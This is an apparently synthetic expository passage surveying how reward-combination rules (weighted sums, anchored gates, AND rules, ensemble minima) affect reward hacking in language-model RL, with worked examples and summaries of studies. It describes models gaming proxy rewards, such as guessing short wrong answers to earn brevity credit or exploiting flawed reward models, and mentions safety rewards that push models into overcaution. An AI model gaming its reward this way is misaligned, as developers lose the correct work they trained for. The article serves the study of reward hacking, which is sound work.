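# Gated versus Weighted-Sum Rewards: What Experiments Show about Reward Hacking

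## The ways of combining rewards and how reward hacking is measured

Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat actions that earn a high reward, which is a numerical score. For a large language model, an action is a whole response to a prompt. The model writes several responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers use this method late in training, after the model has learned to predict text, to make it better at solving problems, following instructions or declining dangerous requests.

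Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish three sources for these numbers. The scorer may be a reward model, a second network that has learned from human comparisons which responses people prefer. It may be another AI model acting as judge. For mathematics and code it can be a program that checks the answer or runs tests. In the usual formulation, training then maximizes

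average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training and π₀ the model at the start. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. Everything the developer wants has to reach the algorithm through the single number R.

Developers usually want more than one thing from a model. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists efficiency, safety and coherence among the properties that recent projects reward alongside accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about small training runs, describes an agent that answers questions by searching documents. Its reward had five parts: the correctness of the answer, the answer's agreement with the retrieved text, and penalties for many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. Correctness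 is the primary reward, and the other four are auxiliary.

A reward of this kind is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as what happens when optimization moves a model toward outputs that score well on the proxy but do worse on the true objective. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes it more plainly as high scores from the reward model and low scores from human evaluators.

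A combined reward can fail even when each of its components is sound. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the sum of two checks, one for a correct answer and one for a response under 200 tokens (word fragments). Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the trained model answered 1 instead of 4, using eight tokens. The reply still earned the full brevity reward, and a bare guess is much easier to produce than a solution. The model compensated for failing the important component by succeeding on an easier one. The rules below differ mainly in how much of this compensation they allow.

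### The combination rules

Let P be the primary reward and A the auxiliary reward, each between 0 and 1. The **weighted sum**, or linear scalarization, is

R = w·P + (1 − w)·A

and extends to any number of rewards as w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ. The weights act as exchange rates. At w = 0.9, a response that loses 0.1 on the primary reward can recover the loss by gaining 0.9 on the auxiliary one.

An **anchored gate** pays the auxiliary reward only on top of primary success. In its hard form,

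R = P + v·A if P ≥ t, and R = P otherwise

where v is the size of the bonus and t the threshold. Liu and colleagues state the same condition as a change to the auxiliary reward, which keeps its value when the primary reward reaches t and becomes zero when it does not. Li and colleagues use a version for yes-or-no rewards, scaled so that the maximum is 1:

R = P · (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a response that satisfies both checks earns 1, a response that is only correct earns 0.5, and a wrong response earns 0 whatever its length. *H2R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) gates a graded reward in the same way. A judge model rates the reasoning in a mathematical solution from 1 to 5, and a correct solution with rating p earns 0.6 + 0.4 · min(1, p/4). A wrong solution earns 0 whatever its rating. Since the lowest rating is 1, every correct solution earns at least 0.7.

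A soft gate replaces the threshold with a gradual opening. Verma scores answers by F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer that runs from 0 to 1, and sets

R = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · A

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and A is the combined auxiliary term, penalties included. The multiplier on A is 0 for a wholly wrong answer, 0.311 at F1 = 0.5 and 0.731 for a perfect answer. Over this range σ moves only between 0.5 and 0.73, so the gate comes close to plain multiplication by F1. Verma prefers it to a hard gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. That reason is weak, since algorithms of this family treat the reward as a given number and never differentiate it. The other reason is better: an almost-right answer still earns a little more for good behavior, so the model has something to learn from before it reaches full correctness. The formula also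 has a side effect. Because the penalties sit behind the gate too, a completely wrong answer pays nothing for wasteful searching.

The term "soft gate" has different meanings in different papers. Tu and colleagues use it for a variant in which a wrong solution can still earn some credit for its reasoning.

A **piecewise override** switches from one reward to another. The best-known example is in *Llama 2*, where S is the score from a safety reward model and H the score from a helpfulness reward model:

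R = S if the prompt carries a safety tag or S < 0.15, and R = H otherwise

Below the safety threshold, only the safety score counts, so helpfulness cannot make up for low safety. Above it, on an untagged prompt, only helpfulness counts, so a response that barely passes the threshold earns as much as a very safe one that is equally helpful. The override therefore has no anchor in the sense used above, because the two rewards never count at the same time.

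The **minimum** and the **product** treat all components alike. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, tested both, with a separate preference model for each of a dozen or so principles such as factuality and conciseness:

R = min(r₁, …, rₙ)  and  R = (r₁ · r₂ · … · rₙ)^(1/n)

The second formula is the geometric mean, which ranks responses exactly as the plain product does when all scores are positive. Suppose one response scores 0.9 and 0.2 on two principles and another scores 0.5 on both. An equal-weight average ranks the first response higher (0.55 to 0.5), while the minimum (0.2 to 0.5) and the geometric mean (0.42 to 0.5) rank it lower. The product still lets a high score partly offset a low one, since raising the 0.9 to 1 would increase the product but leave the minimum unchanged. The minimum and the product both depend on how the scores are scaled.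 A component whose scores run low will be the minimum nearly every time, and a product of negative scores is not meaningful.

Williams also included less strict alternatives to the minimum. The soft minimum is an average that puts most of its weight on the lowest scores, and a temperature setting controls how much. The lower quantile is the score a third of the way up the list when scores are ranked from lowest to highest.

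When every component is yes or no, the minimum and the product both become the **AND rule**, which gives 1 if everything passes and 0 otherwise. In *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) write this rule as a product of checks, such as the tests a program must pass, and compare it with the pass rate, the equal-weight average of the same checks. Under the pass rate, passing one test can make up for failing another. The AND rule doesn't allow this, but it gives a program that passes nine tests out of ten the same zero as a program that passes none.

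An anchored gate and an AND rule both give no reward for a short wrong answer, but they treat a long correct answer differently. The anchored gate rewards any correct answer and adds a bonus if it is brief, while the AND rule rewards only answers that are both correct and brief. When few answers are both, this difference determines whether the model gets a reward signal for learning the task.

### Four responses under four rules

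This example uses a mathematics problem and four responses to it: correct and brief, correct and long, wrong and brief, and wrong and long. The anchored gate is the one from Li and colleagues, with λ = 1.

| Response | Sum, 0.5/0.5 | Sum, 0.9/0.1 | AND rule | Anchored gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Correct and long | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong and brief | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
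| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rules rank the short correct answer first. The equal sum gives the long correct answer and the short wrong one the same reward. Weighting correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1 puts the long correct answer ahead, but a wrong answer still earns more by being short. The gate removes that gain and keeps the long correct answer above both wrong ones. The AND rule also removes it, but gives the long correct answer the same reward as the wrong ones.

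Many current systems do not train on these rewards directly. The algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where r̄ is the mean reward in the group and s its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes a response more probable and a negative one makes it less so. If the four responses above form one group, the long correct answer receives an advantage of 0 under the equal sum, +0.88 under the 0.9/0.1 sum, +0.30 under the anchored gate and −0.58 under the AND rule. So in this group the AND rule pushes the model away from a correct solution, exactly as hard as it pushes it away from a wrong one. And if no response in a group passes every check, all the rewards are zero and so are all the advantages, as Yamashita and colleagues point out; the prompt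 then teaches the model nothing.

In this example, the 0.9/0.1 sum seems to protect correctness best because it gives the long correct answer the largest push. But half the answers in the group are correct, which makes this a favorable case. On harder prompts, normalization can cancel the effect of a small weight, as the next section shows. One variant of the formula drops the division by s. Another, from Liu and colleagues, normalizes each reward separately before adding the results, which changes the scale of the components but still combines them in a sum.

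### How studies measure the harm

The training reward rises whether a model gets better at the intended task or exploits flaws in the reward, so it cannot be used alone to detect reward hacking. Each study therefore needs a second measure that training did not optimize.

One way to measure reward hacking is with a gold reward model, a more trusted model that stands in for human judgment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) established this design. Experimenters train a model against a proxy reward model and record the gold score as the trained model's KL divergence from its starting point grows. The difference between the proxy and gold scores is the reward–gold gap. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold score in these experiments first rises with the square root of the divergence, then stalls or falls.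 In the 2026 paper's own experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters supplies the preference data for training proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion.

This design makes it easy to get an exact score for every response, but the gold model is itself a learned proxy. If the gold and proxy models both score long or confident answers too highly, the gap between their scores will not show that fault.

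Where a task has checkable answers, accuracy on held-out problems serves the same purpose. Verma reports a clear case from the search agent, trained at that stage on the plain weighted sum. By step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of held-out questions answered exactly right had fallen to 19.9 percent, from 26.8 percent at step 500. Li and colleagues use pass@4, the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts, and also record how often the auxiliary behavior appears. With both figures, researchers can tell whether a model has failed to learn or has learned to be brief at the expense of correctness.

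Open-ended tasks need independent judges, human or AI. Meta's team first compared its chat models with ChatGPT using its own reward models, then repeated the comparison with GPT-4 because the reward models might favor a system trained on them. The chat models' advantage shrank under GPT-4, but the latest version still won more than 60 percent of comparisons. Williams used paid human raters for two comparisons and GPT-4-Turbo for all of them. Independent judgment is harder to get for Tu and colleagues, because their problems ask for proofs and a judge model decides whether a proof is correct. The same kind of judgment therefore determines both whether a response passes the gate and how the result is scored. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 grade the responses again, and both put the main training conditions in the same order. This agreement supports the ranking but is weaker evidence against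 errors that all the judges share.

Safety rewards can cause the opposite harm by making a model too cautious. A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless, so a study that reports only a drop in unsafe responses doesn't show whether the model is still helpful. The threshold in *Llama 2* shows how an override can reduce helpfulness. On Meta's test set, 89 percent of the responses that scored below 0.15 for safety were unsafe. The other 11 percent were acceptable, but the rule discarded their helpfulness scores. The threshold caught only 55 percent of the unsafe responses, so on untagged prompts many of the rest would have earned their full helpfulness score.

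### What a fair comparison holds equal

A comparison between a gate and a weighted sum is informative only if the rule is the main difference. The starting model, training data and training budget should be the same. The training data includes the preference data behind any learned reward. Aouad and colleagues find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a rule tested with reward models trained on more comparisons has an advantage. Li and colleagues give every rule the same base model, data and budget, and Yamashita and colleagues match the number of responses sampled in their coding experiments.

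Models trained for the same number of steps can end up at different distances from the starting model. When Li and colleagues trained models on one reward at a time for 300 steps, the auxiliary rewards in mathematics moved the models between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did, measured in KL divergence per token. Since gold scores tend to rise and then fall with distance, a rule can look safer only because it has moved the model less. Plotting each rule's results against divergence, or comparing the rules at matched divergence, guards against this. A gate that limits drift may still be useful, but a smaller learning rate or a larger β might do the same.

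Tuning effort is the hardest item to equalize. A tuned baseline is a weighted sum whose weights were chosen by a search over results after training, such as held-out accuracy or human preference. A single sum with hand-picked weights, such as 0.5/0.5 or 0.9/0.1, does not qualify. The weights in Williams fall in between. They were fitted to human preference data by logistic regression, so they are not arbitrary, but they were chosen to predict which existing responses people preferred rather than to improve the trained model. The regression gave the sycophancy principle a negative weight because people in the data preferred the more sycophantic responses.

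The gate also has settings to tune, namely the threshold, the size of the bonus, and how steeply a soft gate opens. A fair study gives both methods a similar number of tuning trials and selects the best settings on data separate from the final test data. Published comparisons disagree in large part because they differ in how well they meet this standard, according to the audit of their baselines in a later section.

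## What mathematical models predict

In a mathematical model, the combination rule can be the only thing that changes, which makes the comparison fair, but the model leaves out most of what a language model does. Li and colleagues give the fullest analysis of this kind. They reduce training to a choice among three behaviors on a single prompt and prove which behavior group-normalized training selects under different combination rules.

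### Two rewards and three behaviors

Both rewards are yes-or-no, for example P for correctness and A for brevity. Each response follows one of three actions, with these chances of earning the rewards:

| Action | Both | P only | A only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Auxiliary-favoring | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Primary-favoring | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The compatibility of the two rewards, η, is the chance that one response satisfies both. The primary success rate, ρ, is the chance that an attempt at the task succeeds when it does not satisfy both, and it is low for hard prompts. The auxiliary-favoring action always earns the auxiliary reward A, just as a bare guess is always short.

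The first theorem concerns symmetric rules, which treat the two rewards as interchangeable. The equal-weight sum is the main example. If passing one check earns more reward than passing none, passing a further check never lowers the reward, and η and ρ are both below 1, training drives the probability of the auxiliary-favoring action to 1. This holds from any starting point, even when the primary-favoring action is initially much more likely.

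The proof pairs the outcomes of the two actions. With probability η, both actions earn both rewards. In the remaining cases the auxiliary-favoring action is certain to earn one reward, while the primary-favoring action earns one of equal value only with probability ρ. The difference in expected reward is therefore

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) · (reward for one check − reward for none)

which is always positive. Group normalization cannot reverse this, because a response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises.

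With ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the equal sum gives the auxiliary-favoring action an average reward of 0.55 and the primary-favoring action 0.505. This small gap is enough for the auxiliary-favoring action to take over. Li and colleagues computed how the action probabilities change from a start of 50 percent null, 45 percent primary-favoring and 5 percent auxiliary-favoring. The primary-favoring action's probability rises at first, because its reward is higher than the null action's, and then falls as the auxiliary-favoring action's climbs, reaching 99 percent after 10,235 updates. If the developer's true objective is 0.9P + 0.1A, its value rises and then falls toward 0.19, whereas always choosing the primary-favoring action would give 0.83. The curve has the same shape as the gold scores in studies of reward models.

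Whether this outcome is reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. If only correctness matters, it is hacking whenever ρ is above zero. If the developer values the two rewards at v_P and v_A, it is hacking only when ρ · v_P exceeds v_A. It is not hacking if the developer cares as much about brevity as about correctness.

The second theorem covers the anchored gate P · (1 + λA)/(1 + λ), which replaces the symmetric rule. With this gate, training drives the probability of the primary-favoring action to 1 from any starting point and for any positive λ, provided that ρ is above 0 and η is below 1. A response that earns only A gets 0, the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. In the example above, the primary-favoring action reaches 99 percent probability in 395 updates.

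Both theorems model a single prompt, with three adjustable probabilities in place of a network. They use the average update instead of randomly sampled groups, and they omit the KL penalty and the clipping that limits each update in practice. They also describe long-run behavior, and for some values of η and ρ, either result takes more than a million updates to appear.

The most important simplification is that η and ρ never change. A real model gets better at the task during training, and as ρ approaches 1 the advantage of the easier behavior disappears. Because η is fixed, the primary-favoring action always earns the auxiliary reward at the same rate, so the second theorem cannot show that a gate teaches a model to be both correct and brief. The theorem holds equally at λ = 0, where the model is trained on correctness alone. It also assumes that the developer has picked the right reward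 as the anchor and that this reward has no flaws to exploit.

The AND rule falls outside the first theorem because it gives no reward for auxiliary success alone. However, it gives the primary-favoring action no advantage, because both actions satisfy both checks with probability η, as the table shows, and so earn the same expected reward. Li and colleagues prove a boundary case for the gate with the same rewards, in which the action that starts ahead wins. At η = 0, the AND rule never gives any reward. In this model, removing compensation does not protect the task unless the rule still rewards primary success when the auxiliary check fails.

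### When a small weight is enough

The first theorem does not cover a sum with unequal weights, which is what most developers would try. With weights w_P and w_A, the primary-favoring action's lead in expected reward is

(1 − η)(ρ · w_P − w_A)

Under exact policy gradient, an idealized method in which updates follow the true expected reward, this action wins exactly when w_A/w_P is below ρ, the share of attempts that succeed. A sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 has a ratio of 0.11, so it is safe on any prompt where more than 11 percent of attempts succeed. The same inequality also determines whether the outcome counts as hacking. A developer whose training weights match their real priorities therefore gets the right behavior from a plain sum and doesn't need a gate.

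Group normalization breaks this result on hard prompts. Suppose that a group of eight responses contains seven complete failures and one wrong but brief answer. The rewards are w_A once and 0 seven times, with mean w_A/8 and standard deviation √7 · w_A/8. The brief answer's advantage is

(w_A − w_A/8) / (√7 · w_A/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

Normalizing rewards within the group cancels the weight, so the brief answer gets the same advantage whether w_A is 0.5 or 0.001. A lone correct answer in a group of failures would also get this advantage. More generally, if K of n responses share the higher of two rewards, each of those K gets an advantage of √((n − K)/K), however far apart the rewards are.

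A single correct answer in the group restores the effect of the small weight on brevity. If a group has one correct but long answer, one wrong but brief answer and six answers that are both wrong and long, the 0.9/0.1 sum gives the correct answer an advantage of +2.63, the brief one −0.08 and the other six −0.42 each. But if only one response in twenty is correct, 66 percent of eight-response groups contain no correct answer.

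Li and colleagues computed how small the ratio w_A/w_P must be for the primary-favoring action to win when no response can satisfy both checks (η = 0):

| Primary success rate ρ | Exact policy gradient | GRPO, starting 85% primary-favoring | GRPO, starting 60% auxiliary-favoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

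An entry of 1 means any auxiliary weight below the primary weight is safe, and 0 means no weight tested was safe, down to an auxiliary-to-primary ratio of 0.001. On easy prompts, normalization makes the weighted sum more robust than it is under exact policy gradient. On hard prompts, normalization makes the result depend on where training starts, and at ρ = 0.2 or below, even the favorable start fails at every ratio tried.

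Li and colleagues conclude from this that no single weight is safe for a training set that includes hard prompts. That goes a little further than the calculation, which treats each prompt as having its own policy. In a language model all prompts share parameters, so what the model learns from solvable prompts may carry over to hard ones, or the reverse. The result also depends on compatibility. With η = 0.1 and a 45 percent primary-favoring start, primary weights of 1.1, 1.3, 2.0 and 3.9 times the auxiliary weight were enough at ρ = 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, respectively. In Li and colleagues' training runs, covered in a later section, a 0.9/0.1 sum sometimes held and sometimes collapsed.

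*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) independently derives the same cancellation for a method that rewards answers agreeing with the majority of the group. The auxiliary coefficient cancels when all responses agree but generally remains when some disagree. In this derivation, the cancellation holds only while the weighted auxiliary differences are much larger than ε, a small constant that implementations usually add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

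An obvious remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. In the two-reward model, this restores the condition that w_A/w_P stay below ρ. Under the 0.9/0.1 sum, a lone brief answer then gets an advantage of 0.0875, and a lone correct one gets 0.7875. But without the amplification, the auxiliary reward may be too weak for the model to learn from. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. With standard GRPO, its output was correctly formatted 76 percent of the time. Without the division, the figure was 0 percent, averaged over five runs, while accuracy barely changed.

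Another remedy is to normalize each reward separately before adding. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proposes this because a reward that varies more within a group otherwise dominates the sum. It proves that, in the limit of large groups, each reward then has the same correlation with the advantage. Only weights applied after normalization have an effect, since normalization removes earlier ones. A weight of 0.1, for example, reduces the lone brief answer's contribution from 2.65 to 0.26. With equal weights, the two-reward model still favors the easier reward when compatibility is low. At ρ = 0.9 and eight responses per group, this happens below η = 0.18, and above that the outcome depends on the starting point.

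### Groups in which every answer is correct

Normalization can also undermine a gate, and it does so on easy prompts. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, consider eight responses that are all correct, so that all of them pass the gate. Seven have the same auxiliary score and one scores slightly lower, perhaps because it is a few words longer. The primary reward is constant and contributes nothing. The auxiliary reward, normalized separately, gives the odd response a score of −7/√8 ≈ −2.47, whether the difference is 0.01 or 0.5. (The figure is not −2.65 because their standard deviation divides by n − 1.)

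In a second group, four correct answers earn the full auxiliary reward and four wrong answers earn nothing. Each wrong answer scores −1.87 on the two rewards combined. A correct answer that is 0.01 worse on length in the first group is therefore penalized more than a wrong answer in the second.

When every response in a group is correct, only the auxiliary reward ranks them. Reducing its weight after normalization shrinks the penalty but does not change this ranking. Under ordinary GRPO, reducing the weight does not shrink the penalty either. With the anchored gate from the two-reward model, a long correct answer among seven brief correct ones gets an advantage of −√7 at every positive λ, the same as a wrong answer among seven identical correct ones. This does not count as a failure under the second theorem, because all eight responses are correct and the three-action model does not distinguish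 between correct responses. In a real network, training strongly for shorter answers on easy prompts could also shorten the reasoning on hard ones.

Leng and colleagues' remedy is to stop the auxiliary reward from distinguishing between responses that already have the maximum primary score. For yes-or-no correctness, the auxiliary reward then only reinforces the difference between correct and wrong answers. This protects accuracy but defeats the gate's original purpose, because a short correct answer no longer receives a higher reward than a long one. Their analysis also shows that when the task reward is graded, a high auxiliary reward can still compensate for a lower task score among responses that pass the gate. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a response that scores 0.6 on the task and 0.9 on the auxiliary reward still has a higher equally weighted sum than one that scores 0.9 and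 0.2.

### Adding and multiplying

Multiplication offers a way to gate graded rewards without a threshold. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, a different team from the one behind the two-reward model, compare R + λS with R · S, where R is the task reward and S a score that falls with length. Write μ for a mean within the group, σ² for a variance and σ_RS for the covariance of R and S. The advantage under addition is

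[(R − μ_R) + λ(S − μ_S)] / √(σ_R² + λ²σ_S² + 2λσ_RS)

and under multiplication it is

[R(S − μ_S) + μ_S(R − μ_R) − σ_RS] / √Var(RS)

In the first formula, a response gains the same reward for being shorter than average whether it is good or bad. In the second, the task reward R multiplies the length score S, so raising S by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the product for a response with R = 0.9 but only 0.03 for one with R = 0.3. The length signal is therefore weaker for poor responses and disappears at R = 0.

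The paper infers that length control is weak when rewards are low and strengthens as performance improves, but dividing by the standard deviation removes this effect when every response in a group has the same task reward r above zero. The product is then rS, its standard deviation is r times that of S, and the advantage is (S − μ_S)/σ_S, the same as addition would give. A group of uniformly poor responses, all with R = 0.1, therefore gets the same length signal as a group of uniformly excellent ones. Multiplication protects fully only when failure scores exactly zero, or when the group contains a mixture of good and bad responses.

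For yes-or-no correctness, multiplication and gating coincide. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns S. Whether the result is an anchored gate or an AND rule depends on whether S can reach zero. Li, Lou and colleagues use

S = 1 / (1 + α · length / average length)

which never does. At α = 0.33, their setting for mathematics, a correct answer of average length earns 0.75 and one twice as long earns 0.60. Long correct answers keep most of their reward, so the product is anchored.

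The paper also proves a version of the all-correct problem. When every response has the maximum task reward, any response sufficiently longer than the rest gets a negative advantage, however small α is. The paper extends this to groups in which nearly all responses are correct by approximating the group mean as the mean of the correct responses. But a smaller α does help in these groups. If 15 of 16 responses are correct, the one failure pulls the group mean down, so a low enough α keeps all 15 above it. The paper excludes all-correct groups from training, which removes the case that no choice of α can fix.

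### What conjunction pays for, and what it costs

When there are many criteria and no obvious anchor, a developer may require several to be met together. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) works out how this requirement changes the incentive when rewards come from rubrics, the checklists that a judge model applies to open-ended answers. Under a weighted sum, if the probability of meeting one criterion rises by a small amount, the expected reward rises by that amount times the criterion's share of the total weight, regardless of the other criteria.

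The paper instead sorts the criteria into a few dimensions, each of which counts only if all its criteria hold. If criteria hold independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that a dimension counts is the product of its probabilities. Differentiating with respect to one of them gives the marginal payoff:

payoff of criterion i = (dimension's share of the total weight) × (product of the other pⱼ in the dimension)

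Suppose a single dimension has five criteria, four easy ones met 90 percent of the time and a hard one met 20 percent of the time. With an equal-weight sum, each unit of improvement on any criterion raises the expected reward by 0.2. With conjunction, the same improvement raises it by 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 for the hard criterion and 0.9³ × 0.2 ≈ 0.15 for each easy one, so the incentive to improve the hard criterion is 4.5 times as strong as for an easy one.

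This argument describes what the reward favors, and the paper says it does not prove where training converges. Improving a hard criterion may also take much more learning than improving an easy one. Each rubric still adds up scores from two to five dimensions, so success on one can make up for failure on another.

The same product that redirects the incentive can also eliminate it. If the hard criterion is never met, the payoff for the other four is zero. Even without such an obstacle, joint success becomes rare as criteria accumulate. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G responses has identical yes-or-no rewards, and so no signal, as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that one response succeeds. The first term covers groups where every response succeeds and the second covers groups where none does. For independent criteria, each met 70 percent of the time, the second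 term gives:

| Criteria that must all hold | Responses that meet them all | Groups of eight with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 34% | 3% |
| 5 | 17% | 23% |
| 10 | 3% | 80% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 99% |

With ten criteria, a gated reward gives no training signal for four in five prompts on a given pass. Reducing that share to 23 percent, the figure for five criteria, would take groups of about 51 responses instead of eight, more than six times as many samples. With an equal-weight average of five criteria, all eight responses get the same score in fewer than one group in a thousand, so almost every group provides a signal. Partial conjunction falls between the two. Splitting the ten criteria into two gated dimensions of five and adding the results cuts the share of groups without a signal from 80 percent to about 5 percent, but it lets one dimension compensate for the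 other.

These figures assume that meeting one criterion is independent of meeting the others, and the evidence for that is mixed. *SWE-IF* (2025), a benchmark that adds instructions to programming tasks, describes the chance of satisfying all of them as falling multiplicatively. Most of the advanced models it tests score below 50 when there are three or more instructions. *Sanzaru* (2026), which tests whether teams of models can work out from a manual which wires to cut, finds a slower decline. Teams succeed 79 percent of the time when one cut is required. If cuts were independent, they would succeed 31 percent of the time with five, but they succeed 52 percent of the time. A team that has worked out a procedure for the first cut can use it again. Requiring every criterion to be met therefore lowers the success rate less than the table suggests when the criteria draw on the same skill, and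 more when they conflict, as thoroughness and brevity often do.

In a small experiment by Yamashita and colleagues, adding up test results led to correct programs more often than the AND rule did, but it could also lead to programs that nearly always failed a rare case. A program has to print "Fizz", "Buzz" or "FizzBuzz" according to which of two numbers divide the input, and 60 inputs serve as tests. The policy fills three slots, each with a divisor and an output, which allows about 5.5 million programs, two of them correct for the divisors 3 and 5. The researchers trained five times on each of three pairs of divisors, sampling up to 512,000 programs per run. Training with the AND rule never reached a 90 percent chance of producing a correct program. Training on the pass rate, which adds up the tests, reached it in three of five runs for two of the pairs and in one of five for the other.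 In the hardest case, with divisors 3 and 11, programs trained on the pass rate passed 98 percent of tests on average after 153,600 samples, but their chance of passing the test for 33, the first number that both divisors divide, was 0.03 percent.

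## Simulations with a gold reward: the minimum or the mean of several reward models

Researchers have studied the minimum longest in ensembles, where every component measures the same thing. An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same kind of preference data. Their errors differ, so a response that one model scores too high may not score too high on the others. A developer can train on the mean of their scores, which is an equal-weight sum, or on the lowest score. Most comparisons of the two come from simulations with a gold reward model.

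### The gold-reward design

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI devised the simulation for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to score both responses in each pair, and labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons.

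The optimization took two forms. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so no training takes place. For reinforcement learning the team used PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm from which GRPO descends. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores fitted these curves:

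best-of-n: gold score = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β·log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score climbs, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Under best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. A KL penalty acted like early stopping by halting training at an earlier point on the same curve without raising the curve, though the team warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Aouad and colleagues used up to 300,000 comparisons in their 2026 version.

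The paper's simplest model of the problem shows what averaging can do. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. When optimization raises the proxy score by one point, the gold score then rises by

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

This figure is 0.5 when the variances are equal. Averaging five proxies with independent noise cuts the noise variance to a fifth and raises the figure to 0.83. Noise of this kind can slow the rise in the gold score but cannot make the score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data, where the link between proxy and gold score weakens.

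### Five reward models that differ only in their random seed

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues added ensembles to this design. They optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter model against proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and used a gold model of 7 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data. The proxies differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. Because human annotators often disagree, the team also made a version of the data with 25 percent of the labels flipped.

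They compared the mean, the minimum and a variance-penalized mean, which lowers the score when the members disagree:

R = mean − λ · variance

The minimum of an ensemble's scores overrates a response only if every member does. Suppose four of five members give a bad response 0.2 and the fifth, which has a flaw, gives it 3.0, while all five give a sound response 0.6. The mean ranks the bad response first, at 0.76. The minimum scores it 0.2 and the variance-penalized mean, with λ = 0.5, scores it 0.13, so both rank it second.

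In best-of-n sampling, with n up to 12,500 and 44-million-parameter proxies, the mean, the minimum and the variance-penalized mean all reached final gold scores about 30 percent above the average single proxy's with clean labels, and up to about 75 percent above it with noisy ones. No rule's gold score fell with clean labels, and only the mean's eventually fell with noisy labels. The final policies were still nearly equal when compared with a policy that used a single proxy. The gold model scored the mean's policy higher on 57.8 percent of prompts, the minimum's on 58.3 percent and the variance-penalized mean's on 58.2 percent, with standard deviations of about one point.

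The gap was wider under PPO. With 7-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, the mean won only 50.8 percent of comparisons against single proxies, while the minimum won 57.9 percent and the variance-penalized mean won 59.0 percent. The standard deviations were between 3 and 4 points, so the minimum's lead over the mean is suggestive, and the difference between the minimum and the variance-penalized mean is negligible.

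The KL penalty matters as much here as the rule for combining reward models. Without a penalty, the minimum and the variance-penalized mean reduced the fall in gold score but did not prevent it. A penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably hurting performance, whereas a single proxy needed 0.2 and lost a good deal of performance. In the main comparison on noisy labels, the team gave each method the penalty that produced its best final gold score, which was 0.1 for the mean and 0.01 for the others. This is fairer to the mean than a shared penalty would be, although the team used the gold model both to choose the penalties and to score the results.

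Coste and colleagues also measured how far the five reward models disagreed during PPO on noisy labels. The variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times under the mean but only about 20 percent under the variance penalty. The growth under the mean is consistent with the policy moving toward responses that some of the models overrate. The smaller growth under the variance penalty is less informative, because that rule directly penalizes variance.

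It would have been difficult to pick the best single proxy in advance, because the 44-million-parameter proxy that resisted overoptimization was the one with the worst validation loss. Increasing the ensemble from three members to four visibly improved the results, but adding a fifth helped little.

### Human preferences and more varied members

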